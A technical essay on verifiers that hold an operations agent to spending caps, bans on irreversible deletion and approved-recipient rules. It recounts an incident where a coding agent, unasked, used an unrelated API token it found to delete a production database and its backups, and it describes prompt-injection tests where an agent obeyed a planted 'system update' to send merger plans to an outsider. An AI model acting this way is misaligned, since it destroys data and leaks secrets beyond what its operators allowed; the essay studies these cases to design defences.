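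Khan ran a retry loop under five existing tools, and each one exceeded the cap in all 30 runs. Two tracked dollars but checked only after each call had returned, so the call that exceeded the cap still went through. The other three limited the number of steps, which is a poor measure of cost. In a second test, spending under step limits reached as much as 1,395% of the cap. Khan's software, which reserves the money first, stayed within the cap in both tests.

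Reserving the maximum can tie up a lot of money. Khan's default method for estimating the cost of model calls reserved on average 6.2 times their actual cost. At that ratio, a $5,000 budget could cover only about $800 of unsettled charges at a time. Invoices are easier because the amount is known in advance, apart from fees and exchange rates.

**Currencies.** A rule that ignores currency would block an invoice for ¥6,000, which is about $40, and allow one for 1,900 Kuwaiti dinars, which is about $6,000. For the operations agent, the simplest solution is to keep the cap in dollars and convert every payment before checking it. The exchange rate is then a policy fact, so it has to come from a source the agent can't change. The reservation needs a margin for changes in the rate, unless the bank offers a fixed quote.

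Zhu and Wang separate different kinds of budget. A grant might allow $40 and six paid calls, and an action has to fit within both limits. Nobody may exchange one for the other unless an authorized agreement sets out how. This also lets a company limit the number of payments, which would stop a retry loop of tiny charges well before it reached a dollar cap.

**Subscriptions.** When the agent signs up for a service at $300 a month, the verifier checks one $300 action. The supplier then charges $300 every month with no new agent action to check. At sign-up, the verifier should work out the whole commitment, which is $3,600 if the contract runs for at least a year. On each day a charge is due, it should reserve the amount of that charge before it allows any other spending. If the price depends on usage and the contract sets no maximum, the verifier can't apply the reservation rule and should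 refuse or defer the contract.

### Unknown outcomes and refunds

If a payment times out, the budget reserved for it has to stay reserved. Zhu and Wang show why, using a budget of two paid actions, one each for workers A and B. B uses its share. A reserves its share and sends a payment, but the reply gets lost. The coordinator treats A as failed, takes back its share and gives it to B, who spends it. Then A's original payment goes through. The workers have now made three payments from a budget of two, although each step looked correct at the time.

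Waiting longer before giving up doesn't solve this, because a timeout of any length leaves the outcome unknown.

In Zhu and Wang's scheme, a receipt from the payment system settles the reservation. To release it in full after sending the payment, the verifier needs proof that the payment system never accepted the request and never will. A report from the bank that it has no such payment counts only after the bank's gateway has started refusing requests made under the old authorization, because until then the request could still arrive. If neither kind of evidence arrives, the amount stays reserved, or an administrator writes it off permanently. A retry reuses the original key and reservation.

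The system also has to record the reservation before it sends the payment. If it crashes between the two steps, some of the budget stays reserved for a payment that was never sent. Zhu and Wang accept this problem because, if the payment went first, a crash could leave a real payment that the ledger doesn't count.

The verifier shouldn't subtract refunds from settled spending, because the company's rule limits what the agent pays out. A refund differs from a release in that the payment happened and the money came back later. If refunds freed up the daily cap, the agent could pay out $5,000, get it back and pay out another $5,000 on the same day. A refund of last week's payment would also raise today's limit. Zhu and Wang similarly hold that a refund may repair the damage but doesn't mean that the spending stayed within the budget.

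### Dividing a budget among agents

An operations agent may hand parts of its work to sub-agents and give each one a share of the budget. For example, a $5,000 budget might be split into $2,000 for sub-agent A, $1,500 for sub-agent B and $1,500 for the coordinator. The shares must still total $5,000 if a message arrives twice or a machine crashes.

Khan addresses part of this with a small library in the programming language Rust. The library represents a budget as an object that a program can spend from, split or hand over, but not copy. After a split, the program can no longer use the original. Khan wrote nine test programs that broke these rules, and the compiler rejected all nine. If a programmer forgets the lock in Python, the program overspends, whereas the equivalent Rust program doesn't compile.

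The program, though, enforces the dollar limit by ordinary subtraction as it runs, without help from the compiler. The limit holds only if estimates are high enough and providers report their charges correctly. A four-line Python counter kept to the cap just as well with one agent, and a Python counter with a proper lock did so with several. Khan's guarantee covers the source code but not the compiled program, and only within a single process. It also doesn't cover reasoning models, which may bill for hidden text that the caller's output limit doesn't restrict.

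**Several machines.** Zhu and Wang extend the idea to agents on separate machines. To give A $2,000, the coordinator's ledger first deducts the amount and marks it as in transit, so that neither side can spend it. A shared record then changes once, from "pending" to either "accepted" or "cancelled". After a crash, both sides go by that record. If the message arrives a second time, the decision already exists and A gets nothing extra. At every moment, the following amounts have to add up to the original budget:

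available + in transit + reserved + outcome unknown + spent + written off = issued

Suppose A has spent $300 of its $2,000 share and has sent another $600 in payments with unknown outcomes when it crashes. The coordinator first has the gateway refuse new payments under A's old share. It then finds out what happened to the $600 or writes it off, and then gives the untouched $1,100 to a replacement. It can't take back the full $1,700 immediately because some of the $600 may already have been paid.

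Adding up the balances that sub-agents report is unsafe because two of them may include the same $500, which would then be counted as $1,000. Zhu and Wang therefore allow two shares to merge only if they come from different parts of the original budget and the merged share replaces them both.

Dividing the budget among agents in advance lets them work while they are cut off from each other. Zhu and Wang prove that disconnected agents can't safely spend from a shared remainder. Suppose two disconnected agents both know that one unit is left, and each must be able to spend it without contacting the other. If both receive a request, neither can tell that the other has one too, so both spend the unit. With a divided budget, however, one agent may run out while another has money it doesn't need.

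Zhu and Wang checked all 16,592 reachable states of a small model with two actors and two units of budget, and found no overspending. They also ran ten scenarios on a working prototype, killing its processes nine times, and found no violations. When they deliberately put the timeout refund back in, their checks detected it. The prototype didn't include transfers between separate ledgers or the merging of shares, so the evidence for those comes only from proofs and small models. The proofs also assume that agents can pay only through the gateway.

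A company that pays all its invoices from one bank account probably doesn't need any of this. Its agents can share one ledger and reserve from the same $5,000. But a busy agent can use up the budget before the others get a turn. When Khan ran four sub-agents on a shared budget, they kept to the cap, though one made 11 calls and another only 2.

### Fixed periods, rolling windows and refilling limits

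"At most $5,000 in any one day" has more than one meaning. If the day is a calendar day, the agent can pay $5,000 at 11:55 p.m. and another $5,000 ten minutes later. The rule must also specify which time zone's midnight applies.

A rolling window counts everything spent in the past 24 hours, so an agent can't get around the cap by spending just before and just after a midnight reset. The verifier has to store the time of each payment, and budget becomes available again as old payments drop out of the window. Reservations must not drop out with age, because a payment with an unknown outcome may still go through.

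A refilling limit gives an agent a spending allowance. Payments reduce the allowance, which refills at a steady rate up to a fixed maximum. *Give the Agent a Budget, Not a Token* (Malhotra, 2026) recommends such a limit for every action that changes something. Malhotra works on testing infrastructure at Anthropic, where an agent once deleted about 200 computing workloads in 90 seconds. A neighbouring team then capped deletions per hour. Routine work within a refilling limit needs no approval, and an agent that uses up its allowance regains it automatically over time.

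It's easy to set a refilling limit too high. The most it can let out in any period is its capacity plus whatever flows in during that period. A tank that holds $5,000 and refills at $5,000 a day therefore allows almost $10,000 in 24 hours. To keep to $5,000, the capacity and a day's refill together have to stay within that amount:

| Limit | Most the agent can pay out in any 24 hours |
|---|---|
| $5,000 per calendar day | $10,000 |
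| $5,000 per rolling 24 hours | $5,000 |
| Holds $5,000, refills at $5,000 a day | $10,000 |
| Holds $2,000, refills at $125 an hour | $5,000 |

The last version still allows the largest permitted invoice, but over a longer period it allows only $3,000 a day on average. For the operations agent, a rolling window is closest to the wording of the rule. A refilling limit is more useful as an addition, to slow down an agent stuck in a loop. None of these limits stops an agent from spending the full allowance every day, so a company may also want a monthly cap.

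Each of these limits also has to apply to the right agent. If an agent can choose the name under which the verifier counts its spending, it can get a new budget by changing the name. Malhotra uses a trusted proxy to add the agent's identity to every request, and any jobs the agent starts inherit that identity. The company's daily cap is simpler to protect, because the verifier can count all payments from the account, whichever agent made them.

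### Spending limits in agent-payment standards

Several new protocols let one agent pass limited authority to another in a signed token. One of them, AIP, has a field called budget_usd, which each agent in the chain can lower for the next but can't raise. Zhu and Wang point out that this figure limits each token separately and doesn't track total spending, so the software that runs the agents still has to add it up. If two sub-agents each receive a valid token with a $5,000 budget, together they could spend $10,000.

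Two other proposals also don't track how much money is left. Attenuating Authorization Tokens can restrict which tools an agent uses, with which arguments and for how long. A draft standard for transaction tokens passes on who is acting and for whom. A token can therefore express the $2,000 limit on a single payment, but the company has to enforce the daily cap in its own ledger.

A prepaid wallet does keep a balance. Khan describes ATXP, a payment service that rejects further requests once an agent's wallet is empty, although it can't stop a request already under way from exceeding the balance. Khan recommends using provider limits as a backstop for the program's own checks. For the operations agent, this could be a separate bank account without an overdraft. Each morning, the company should bring the balance up to $5,000 rather than add $5,000, because otherwise unspent money would build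 up and raise the limit.

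## Rules against destructive deletion

The operations agent's second limit forbids it to delete production records beyond recovery. A payment is easy to recognise as a payment, but an action that destroys data may not look like a deletion:

| Action | What the company loses |
|---|---|
| Saving an empty file over a contract | The text of the contract |
| Truncating a database table | Every row in the table |
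| Replacing a database server with a new one | Everything on the old server |
| Removing one customer from a database with cascades | The customer's orders as well |
| Shortening a retention period from 90 days to 7 | Everything older than a week |
| Destroying an encryption key | Every file encrypted with that key |

A rule that searches commands for certain words will miss equivalent actions that don't use those words. The rule should instead depend on which data existed before the action and how much of it people can still read afterwards.

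The state delta can look harmless even when an action leads to data loss. Shortening a retention period changes one setting and removes nothing until the system next purges old records, so the verifier has to work out which records would be deleted under the new period. Destroying an encryption key makes the files it protects unreadable but leaves them in place, with the same names and sizes.

### What counts as beyond recovery

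The rule is: no protected item that exists before an action may be absent, or beyond recovery, after it.

A company may want to enforce "absent" literally for a few items, such as the payment ledger, so that the agent can't remove them at all. The limit on the operations agent is looser and lets it remove a production record if someone can restore it. If L is the set of protected items that the action would leave neither intact nor recoverable, the rule for the operations agent is that L must be empty (L = ∅).

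The verifier has to compare the contents of items, because saving an empty file over a contract destroys the contract but keeps its name. Applied strictly, this rule counts every edit as a loss, since correcting a phone number destroys the old number. The company can either keep a history of changes, which makes edits recoverable, or list the fields whose old values matter.

Once the original is gone, its copy counts as a protected item too. Otherwise the agent could move records to a recycle bin, which the rule allows, and then empty the bin.

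The same deletion call can be harmless or irreversible, depending on whether copies of the data exist. *POLAR* (2026), a paper on preventing harmful tool calls, draws on automated planning to define an action as reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the earlier state.

 That is too weak for a verifier, because a way back may exist that nobody knows. A record is recoverable in the sense that matters here if it passes three checks:

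1. A copy of its current contents exists.
2. The action that removes the record can't destroy the copy.
3. Someone can restore the copy within a stated time, such as four hours.

Before allowing a deletion, the verifier has to check when the backup was made as well as whether it exists, because last night's backup doesn't contain this morning's orders. It has to compare the time of the backup with the time each record last changed.

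Backups, even in several places, don't help if the deletion reaches all of them. Google Cloud's *About backups* describes a service that stores backups independently of the volume (a virtual disk), so that customers can still restore them after losing the volume. By contrast, *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, from the hosting company Railway, warns that wiping a volume deletes all of its backups. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* (2024) describes a deletion that replication across regions didn't stop. The fund kept its data only because it had a backup with another company.

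Backups can fail when someone tries to restore them. In *Postgres backup restore creates volume that never attaches, then is garbage-collected*, mycal2 describes trying to restore a database whose new volume never attached to it. Railway's staff eventually recovered the data another way. Railway's guide advises customers to practise restoring into a scratch database and to record how long it took and how old the copy was. The verifier can't run a practice restore before every deletion, so it has to rely on the stored date and result of the last one.

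*Can You Undo It?* (2026) treats reversibility as a recovery procedure declared in advance. It sorts tool calls into five classes, R0 to R4, and by default refers any call classed R2 or higher to a person. The classifier doesn't make the backups or run the recovery, so a class is only as reliable as the declaration it is based on.

Recovery can also destroy data. Restoring a saved copy of a file may erase a colleague's later work, and restoring a Railway backup removes any newer backups. Restores should therefore go through the verifier too.

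### The PocketOS deletion

On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use for bookings, payments and customer records. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the company's founder, Crane, the agent was Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing.

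The agent ran into a credential mismatch and, without asking, set out to fix it by deleting a Railway volume. To do that, it needed an API token, a key that lets a program give commands to Railway. It found one in a file unrelated to its task.

Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to everything in the account. Crane writes that Railway's tokens couldn't be restricted. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that narrower tokens existed but the steps for creating a token didn't make it obvious which kind to pick.

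The agent then sent a single request containing the command volumeDelete and the volume's ID. Railway asked for no confirmation, and the deletion took nine seconds. The volume held the production data and, by Crane's account, its backups. Railway had warned in its documentation that wiping a volume deletes its backups. Crane's most recent usable backup was three months old.

On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from companies that no longer had their bookings. Crane restored the old backup and spent the day helping his customers rebuild the rest from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data.

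Railway recovered the data, and Crane announced this on 27 April. Abdelwahab writes that the deletion had cascaded to the backups and made them look unavailable. He adds that Railway keeps its own off-site "disaster backups", but he doesn't say outright that the recovered data came from them.

Before the PocketOS incident, Railway kept volumes deleted through its dashboard for 48 hours, but its API call deleted them at once. Another customer, antjanlaban, had lost a production volume through the same call eleven days earlier, and a Railway employee told them that the window applied only to the dashboard (*Postgres volume lost*, 2026). After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the window to the API (*Changelog #0288*, 2026) and also delayed the deletion of backups.

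Press accounts differ on several points. The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup's Entire Database in 9 Seconds* dates the deletion to 25 April. Techzine reports that PocketOS couldn't fully recover the recent data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that the data was recovered "apparently in full", which matches Railway's account. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) says the agent misread an instruction to clean up unused resources and bypassed a soft delete, but Crane's post mentions no such instruction and the API had no soft delete.

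### Which rule would have stopped it

Crane asked the agent to explain itself, and its answer quoted a rule from its instructions against running destructive Git commands unless the user asks for them. An explanation that a model writes afterwards is weak evidence of why it acted, but the wording of the rule is instructive. Deleting a Railway volume isn't a Git command, so a program enforcing the rule as written would have let the call through. Other rules would have done better or worse:

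| Rule | Would it have stopped the call? | Facts it needs |
|---|---|---|
| No destructive Git commands | No | None |
| At most 100 items deleted per action | No, since the call deleted one volume | The number of items |
| No changes outside staging | Yes | Which environments use the volume |
| No protected item lost beyond recovery | Yes | Whether the volume is protected, where its backups are, and whether this call deletes at once |

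The facts have to come from Railway, not the agent, which wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. They also have to be precise. If a builder had recorded the 48-hour window as applying to every deletion on Railway, the last rule would have allowed the call.

A copy of the data turned out to have survived, but it would still have failed the third check, because for more than a day nobody could promise to restore it. Guidance from the University of Cambridge distinguishes between recovery after an everyday accident, such as a mistaken deletion, and recovery after a disaster, which can have very different targets. Railway told another customer, shkumbin, in *Project deletion recovery / data restoration request*, that it doesn't recover data lost through users' own actions. A provider's disaster copy shouldn't count as a backup unless the provider has agreed to restore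 from it.

None of these rules would have run if the verifier had covered only Cursor's declared database tools, because the agent sent its request straight to Railway. To apply them, the verifier would have needed to hold the only token that could delete volumes.

### One clean-up under different rules

Suppose the operations agent proposes to delete 1,150 inactive customer records, which would go to a recycle bin for 30 days. The deletion would cascade to the customers' signed contracts, which don't go to the bin. When the verifier tries the deletion in a transaction, it finds that 1,200 records would leave the live tables and that 50 of them, all contracts, would be permanently lost.

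Under the recoverability rule, L contains 50 items, so the verifier blocks the action and names the contracts. If they belong to 20 of the customers, the agent can propose the clean-up again for the other 1,130, and it will pass. Other rules treat the original request differently:

| Rule | 1,150 customer records | 50 contracts |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on removing any record | Stay | Stay |
| At most 1,000 items per action | Stay | Stay |
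| At most 2,000 items per action | Go to the bin | Lost |
| 48-hour delay | Go to the bin after 48 hours | Lost after 48 hours unless someone cancels |
| Conversion into a reversible delete | Go to the bin | Go to the bin |

**A ban** takes few facts to apply and suits records that nobody should ever remove. Here it would also stop 1,150 harmless removals, and the agent couldn't do its job. A softer version requires a person's consent. Prisma's database tools block the most destructive commands from agents they detect until a human agrees. In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, Madden (2026) blames the tools rather than the agents for catastrophic commands like these, but Madden is writing for the company that sells the alternative.

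**A limit on the number of items** slows down an agent stuck in a loop, but ignores whether the items can be restored. The agent could split the clean-up into two batches of 600 and stay under a limit of 1,000, so the verifier has to add up deletions over time, as it does with payments. It should count the 1,200 records in the delta, not the 1,150 in the request. The unit matters too, because a volume counts as one item even if it holds the whole database.

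**A delay** gives people time to notice a mistake. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes, so a 48-hour delay would have been more than enough. But a missing contract might go unnoticed until its renewal date. In *Need to restore a deleted project with production data* (2026), a customer asked Railway to restore a project after the 48-hour window had closed, and an employee replied that it could no longer be recovered. A recycle bin has the same weakness because it only delays deletion by 30 days, so the company has to decide whether that is long enough for each kind of record.

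A delay also covers only the operations that the vendor applied it to. In May 2026, after Railway's change, muckenhammer-create (2026), in *Production Data Loss*, asked about a replaced volume and learned that the 48-hour delay applied to deleting a volume but not to wiping it. Another customer, docrocket-mad, in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, lost the tables inside a running database. The volume was intact, so the safeguard for deleted volumes didn't apply. Testing the undo is also worthwhile, because in *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* (2026), a user attached a soft-deleted volume to a service but still couldn't get at the data.

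**Conversion into a reversible delete** keeps the data. A soft delete marks a record as deleted and hides it from ordinary searches. Because the database doesn't remove the row, soft-deleting a customer doesn't trigger the cascade to its contracts. The builder then has to hide the contracts with the customer and make sure that a restore brings back both.

Where a system has no soft delete, the tool can save a copy before deleting anything. *Parallax* (2026) proposes taking a snapshot before any file overwrite, file deletion, configuration change or database write. The snapshot passes the second check only if the agent can't delete it. Restoring a snapshot can't undo effects in outside systems, so *Parallax* recommends human approval for those.

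The verifier can only allow, block or defer an action, so the tool should handle converting deletions into archiving. The company can give the operations agent a tool that archives records and withhold the one that permanently deletes them. This is probably the best default, with the recoverability rule as a backup to catch cascading deletions that the tool's author overlooked. A daily limit on the number of archived records would then keep a mistake small enough for someone to reverse in an afternoon.

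### Erasing data on purpose

Some data must be permanently deleted. European law, for example, gives people the right to have a company erase their personal data in many circumstances. Leaving the data in an archive wouldn't satisfy such a request, and the recoverability rule would block permanent deletion.

The exception should list exact items instead of switching the rule off. An employee who handles privacy requests writes an erasure order that lists the records and has an expiry date. If E is the set of items on valid orders, the rule becomes L ⊆ E, so everything the action destroys must be on a valid order. Suppose an order lists 38 records about one customer, but the predicted delta shows 41 lost, and the extra three are invoices that the company must keep for its accounts. The verifier blocks the action and reports the three invoices.

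The agent must not be able to write or change erasure orders. An email asking for erasure may be genuine or may come from someone who wants to destroy evidence, so an employee should find out which before creating the order.

Once an erasure is approved, surviving copies become a problem. *Always-On Agents* found that none of the work it surveyed formally specifies how a deletion should spread to dependent entries, indexes and summaries. Data in a ledger that nobody can alter can't be deleted. A system that records which data came from which can follow the links, but it loses them when an agent condenses several records into one summary. The operations agent's notes may contain such a summary of the customer's file, so the erasure order must cover them too. If the company restores an old backup, it must reapply past erasure orders, or the customer's data will return.

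A successful reply from the deletion tool doesn't prove that the data is gone. In *Detached volume cannot be deleted*, the Railway user alfer-svg called volumeDelete twice and got "true" each time, yet the volume remained. After a deletion, the verifier should read the state again and close the order only once the listed items are gone.

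## Rules on who may receive money or information

The operations agent's third limit is that it may send documents only to recipients on the company's list. The simplest version of this rule compares the address in an email's "to" field with the list. It would miss anyone copied on the email, a former contractor on a mailing list and a share link that anyone can open. It would also let the agent send a salary file to a listed supplier.

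The rule must require that everyone who could read something because of the action is an approved recipient. Most of the work goes into identifying these people. If the verifier can't identify them all, it should block the action or defer.

### Finding everyone who would receive it

Because people can share a name, the verifier has to resolve a name to one record with its own permanent identifier, and defer if several records fit. In Wu and Gong's benchmark, the three contacts named John Chen are an inactive outside lawyer, an active outside lawyer and an employee who manages legal operations. A soft rule in Sentinel covers part of this problem. It triggers a clarification request if the agent picks one contact and another with the same name belongs to the current project. A hard rule blocks messages to anyone whose record is inactive.

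The verifier should check the address itself and ignore the display name next to it, because a sender can type anything there.

In Wu and Gong's translation rules, an email has only a "to" field and a body. A real verifier also has to include the cc and bcc fields. Other actions count as sending too:

| Action | Who can read something afterwards |
|---|---|
| Replying to all | Everyone on the earlier message |
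| Creating a share link | Anyone who gets hold of the link, unless it is limited to named people |
| Adding someone to a shared folder | That person, including files that others add later |
| Sending a calendar invitation | Every invitee, and anyone who can view their calendars |
| Posting in a chat channel | Every member, often including people who join later |
| Calling a web address | Whoever runs the server |

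An agent can send a customer's details to a server by putting them in the address of a web page it fetches. This is easy to overlook because fetching a page looks like reading. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier called FORGE that checks outgoing web requests as well as tool calls, even when a tool makes the request in its own code. FORGE covers only the web libraries that the builder has connected to it, so code that opens its own network connection can still bypass it.

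The agent's replies are also messages, and they go to an outsider when the agent chats with a supplier. Sentinel checks tool calls but not replies.

### A message to 41 addresses

Suppose the agent proposes to email a site plan to a mailing list for a building project. The verifier gets the list's members from the mail system, expands any lists inside it and removes duplicates. This leaves 41 addresses, of which 36 belong to employees, four to current contractors and one to a contractor who left in May. Only the former contractor's address is not in A, so the verifier blocks the email and names that address in the reason.

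The agent can then propose sending the same email to the other 40 addresses, and the verifier will allow it. The company should also tell whoever maintains the mailing list about the contractor. Otherwise the contractor will still receive whatever employees send to the list.

The email has to go to the 40 addresses the verifier checked, not to the list's name, because someone could join the list between the check and the commit. If another company runs the list and doesn't reveal who is on it, the verifier can't find R and should defer. Even a full expansion can miss recipients, because a mailbox on the list may forward everything to another address.

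### Addresses, domains and bank accounts

The company can list recipients in several ways:

| Entry | Whom it admits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A single address | One mailbox | Blocks a supplier's new bookkeeper until someone adds her |
| A whole domain | Everyone with an address there, now and later | Admits people who have no need for the documents |
| A bank account | Whoever controls the account | Doesn't show whether this is the right account for the invoice |

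Allowing a whole domain saves work and suits routine documents such as payment notices, but listing single addresses is safer for confidential ones. Domain entries don't suit public email services, where anyone can open an account. The verifier must compare the full domain name, because a check that an address ends in "acme.com" would also admit "notacme.com".

Payments need stricter entries because many payment systems route money by account number and ignore the name. If the rule checks only the supplier's name, a fraudster can get a payment approved by sending an invoice with a real supplier's name and a different account number.

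Checking the name against one list and the account against another doesn't fully solve this. With 200 suppliers that have one account each, two separate lists allow 200 × 200 = 40,000 combinations, of which only 200 are correct. A dishonest supplier could copy another supplier's invoice, put its own account number on it and collect the money. Each entry therefore has to bind a supplier to its account. If P is the set of approved pairs, the rule is:

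(supplier on the invoice, destination account) ∈ P

It is safer still if the agent supplies only the invoice number and the payment tool takes the account from the supplier's record.

### Which documents each recipient may have

The rule for documents also has to check each document against each recipient, because a supplier may receive its own invoice but not a salary file. For every document d in a message and every recipient r, the company's policy must permit the pair (d, r). All 40 approved people on the building list may receive the site plan, but a salary file would fail the check for the contractors and most of the employees.

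Sentinel's information-flow rule works this way. It reads the document's audience label and applies one of four tests:

- Only people in personnel roles may receive a document for personnel.
- Nobody outside the company may receive a document with the label "untrusted".
- A document for partners passes, and so does one for lawyers if the recipient has the right role.
- For any other document, Sentinel ranks both the document and the recipient on a scale, External < Team < Internal < Restricted. The document's level must not be above the recipient's.

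In the earlier example of the summary for Tom, the partner brief passes the third test. The financial report falls under the fourth test and fails it because Internal is above External.

A builder should add a check that the recipient of a partner document is a partner, because the rule on its own would let the brief go to any outsider. A single scale also doesn't distinguish between two suppliers, because both are External. For the operations agent, the permission should depend on the link between document and recipient, so an invoice may go to the supplier named on it but to no other supplier.

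These rules depend heavily on correct labels. When Wu and Gong removed every scope label, which records where a document or person falls on the scale, Sentinel's detection rate fell from 100% to 40%. Removing the audience labels lowered it only to 90%. A company that can't label everything at once should probably start by labeling which people and documents are internal.

Sometimes the user types a confidential figure into the chat, so there is no document to label. Sentinel searches each email for dollar amounts and precise percentages that also appear in confidential documents, and treats a match as if the agent were sending the document. This catches "$2.31 million" but misses paraphrases such as "a little over two million".

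### Tracking what the agent has read

When the agent writes an email in its own words, the verifier has no attachment to check. It needs to know what the agent had read before writing. In *SPA* (2026), a summary inherits the combined restrictions of everything that went into it, so summarising a confidential file doesn't make it less confidential. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) keeps a running label that combines the restrictions on everything read so far. For confidentiality, the label records who may see the data. If readers(d) is the set of people who may read document d, then:

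readers(message) = readers(d₁) ∩ readers(d₂) ∩ … ∩ readers(dₙ)

Employees and partners may read the brief, but only employees may read the report. The summary draws on both documents, so it can't go to Tom, who isn't an employee.

A decision can reveal information too. Suppose the agent emails a supplier only if the salary file shows that a certain manager earns more than $100,000. A supplier who knows this condition can infer from the email's arrival that the manager earns more than that, whatever the email contains. *SPA* therefore applies a file's restrictions to any action whose execution depends on the file.

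FORGE is the current version of a system that Palumbo and colleagues first presented in February 2026 as the Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems (PCAS). FORGE records every message, tool call and tool result as a node in a dependency graph and links each one to the events it may depend on. A message from the model depends on all the messages the model received. Before an action runs, FORGE follows the links backwards to find everything that could have influenced it.

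For a single agent, this is about as coarse as Sentinel's list of documents. The graph is more useful with several agents. If one agent reads the salary file and sends nothing to a second agent working at the same time, the second agent's emails don't depend on the file.

FORGE's rules are in Datalog, a logic language in which ":-" means "if" and a comma means "and". The pair rule for the operations agent could look like this:

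```
Deny(a) :- Sends(a, r), DependsOn(a, d), Document(d),
           not MayReceive(r, d).
DependsOn(a, d) :- DependsOn(a, m), DependsOn(m, d).
```

The first rule denies action a if a sends something to recipient r and depends on a document d that r may not receive. The second rule extends the dependency through any number of steps, such as when a file is used in a note and the note is used in an email. A denial overrides any rule that allows the action. If no rule applies, FORGE uses a default, which should be to block the action.

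Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on an agent that had to summarise a document about a company and email the summary. The document contained a fake system update with instructions to send top-secret merger plans to an outside "auditor". With only a warning in its prompt, the agent sent the plans in all five trials. Under each of three FORGE configurations, it never sent them and still completed a harmless email task every time. These results show that FORGE can block this attack, but five trials with one attack and one small model are too little evidence to estimate how often it would succeed.

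One of the three configurations blocks an outgoing email only if both untrusted text and sensitive data have influenced it. That stops this attack, but it doesn't stop the agent from attaching a salary file by mistake when it has read nothing untrusted, so the operations agent also needs the pair rule.

Other tests covered business rules. In simulated customer-service tasks, the share that agents completed rose from 74.7% to 81.5% for an airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for a shop, though one of the three models did slightly worse on the airline tasks. The median check took less than a millisecond. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) cites a larger effect for PCAS, with policy compliance rising from 48% to 93% and no violations in monitored runs. The compliance rate and the violation count presumably measure different things, since zero violations would otherwise mean 100% compliance.

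### When tracking blocks harmless messages

A rule can block a message because the agent opened an unrelated file earlier. For example, if an operations agent opens the salary file in the morning, the rule stops it from writing "We have received your invoice" to a supplier in the afternoon. Researchers call this problem *label creep*.

*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulates how far labels spread when several agents share a task. The simulation generated 1,000 tasks of 20 tool calls each and measured the share of calls made under a sensitive label. Dividing the work among more agents lowered that share, as did keeping the sensitive tools with particular agents. When four of the 20 calls were sensitive, routing messages through a central agent raised the share by about 5 percentage points compared with direct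 links. Labels still spread under every arrangement. The simulation used no language models and counted every labelled call as a loss, although a verifier would allow many of them. It is therefore better evidence for how to arrange agents than for how much work a company would lose. It suggests that a separate agent with its own memory should handle personnel files instead of the operations agent.

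Another remedy is to estimate which inputs the model used. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this from the model's attention, the internal weights that determine how much each part of the input contributes. When set to miss about 1% of the inputs that mattered, the tool ruled out 44% to 66% of those that didn't. In a test with an agent, it removed about half of the unnecessary labels. The 1% is an average and holds only if new calls resemble the ones used to set the threshold, so the method is poorly suited to protecting files that must never leak.

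A company can also make narrow exceptions, which *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls *declassification*. For example, the agent could trigger a fixed confirmation message in which a tool fills in the invoice number from the ledger. The model writes none of the text, so it can't include a salary. In one FORGE deployment, a personal assistant drafted a reply about when its user was free and included his medical appointments. A rule that calls a judging model rejected the draft. The assistant then received only the draft and the reason for the rejection, and wrote a version that gave only times. The revised reply was still useful, but this method depends on the judging model detecting every private detail.

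### Checking where the recipient came from

A verifier can avoid some of these blocks by checking who chose the recipient. Palumbo and colleagues compared the two approaches on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and chat tasks in which some tool results contain an attacker's instructions. Their information-flow policy blocked consequential actions once the agent had read anything untrusted, and also stopped confidential data from going to unauthorised destinations. Their *provenance* policy checked whether the user had requested the effect and whether the destination came from a permitted source. All the agents also received the user's request again after each batch of tool results:

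| Added defence | Harmless tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 14.1% |
| Information-flow policy | 33.2% | 0.6% |
| Provenance policy | 62.5% | 0.9% |

The provenance policy prevented nearly as many attacks and let the agent finish almost twice as many tasks, but it still stopped the agent from finishing about a quarter of the tasks it could complete without the policy. The information-flow figure includes blocks caused by untrusted text, so it overstates how much tracking confidential files alone would reduce task completion.

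*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a system that combines both kinds of check. Before each call, one check looks for a path from protected data or untrusted text to an unsafe effect. The other compares the call's effects with what the user's authenticated request authorised, including the target, arguments, budget and expiry time. Text from the model can't create or widen this authority. If an invoice contains the line "send a copy to our auditor", the auditor doesn't become an authorised recipient, even if the agent repeats the line as its own plan.

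One experiment tested the system's parts separately, using one model on a set of AgentDojo cases. Attacks succeeded 37.4% of the time without a defence, and either check alone reduced this to zero. But the path check alone cut completed tasks from 76.8% to 13.6%, while the authority check alone cut them to 64.6%. The complete system completed 67.2% of tasks.

The version of PACE that Li, Wang and colleagues tested can restore a call that the path check blocked if the authority check accepts it. This keeps the agent useful, but the proof that protected data is kept separate from the unsafe effect no longer applies to a restored call. PACE recognises protected values in encodings such as base64, but not in a paraphrase or a translation.

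The operations agent should send money or information only to recipients who are both on the company's list and covered by the user's request, and a request should never add anyone to the list. The pair rule still has to run, because a user can ask the agent to share a folder without knowing that it contains a restricted file.

### Adding a new recipient

The agent must not be able to add entries to the list of approved recipients, because it could then approve recipients itself. It also reads invoices and emails from strangers, any of whom could try to get it to add an account. Having the agent confirm the account details by email wouldn't help if the email address came from the same fraudulent invoice as the details.

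The agent can prepare a request to add a supplier, with the supplier's name, the proposed account and the invoice. An employee in finance then phones the supplier on a number from an earlier contract, not one from the invoice, and asks for the account number. In some countries the bank can also compare the supplier's name with the account holder's. A second employee, who didn't order the goods, approves the entry. A change of account goes through the same steps as a new supplier, because fraudsters often pose as an existing supplier with new bank details.

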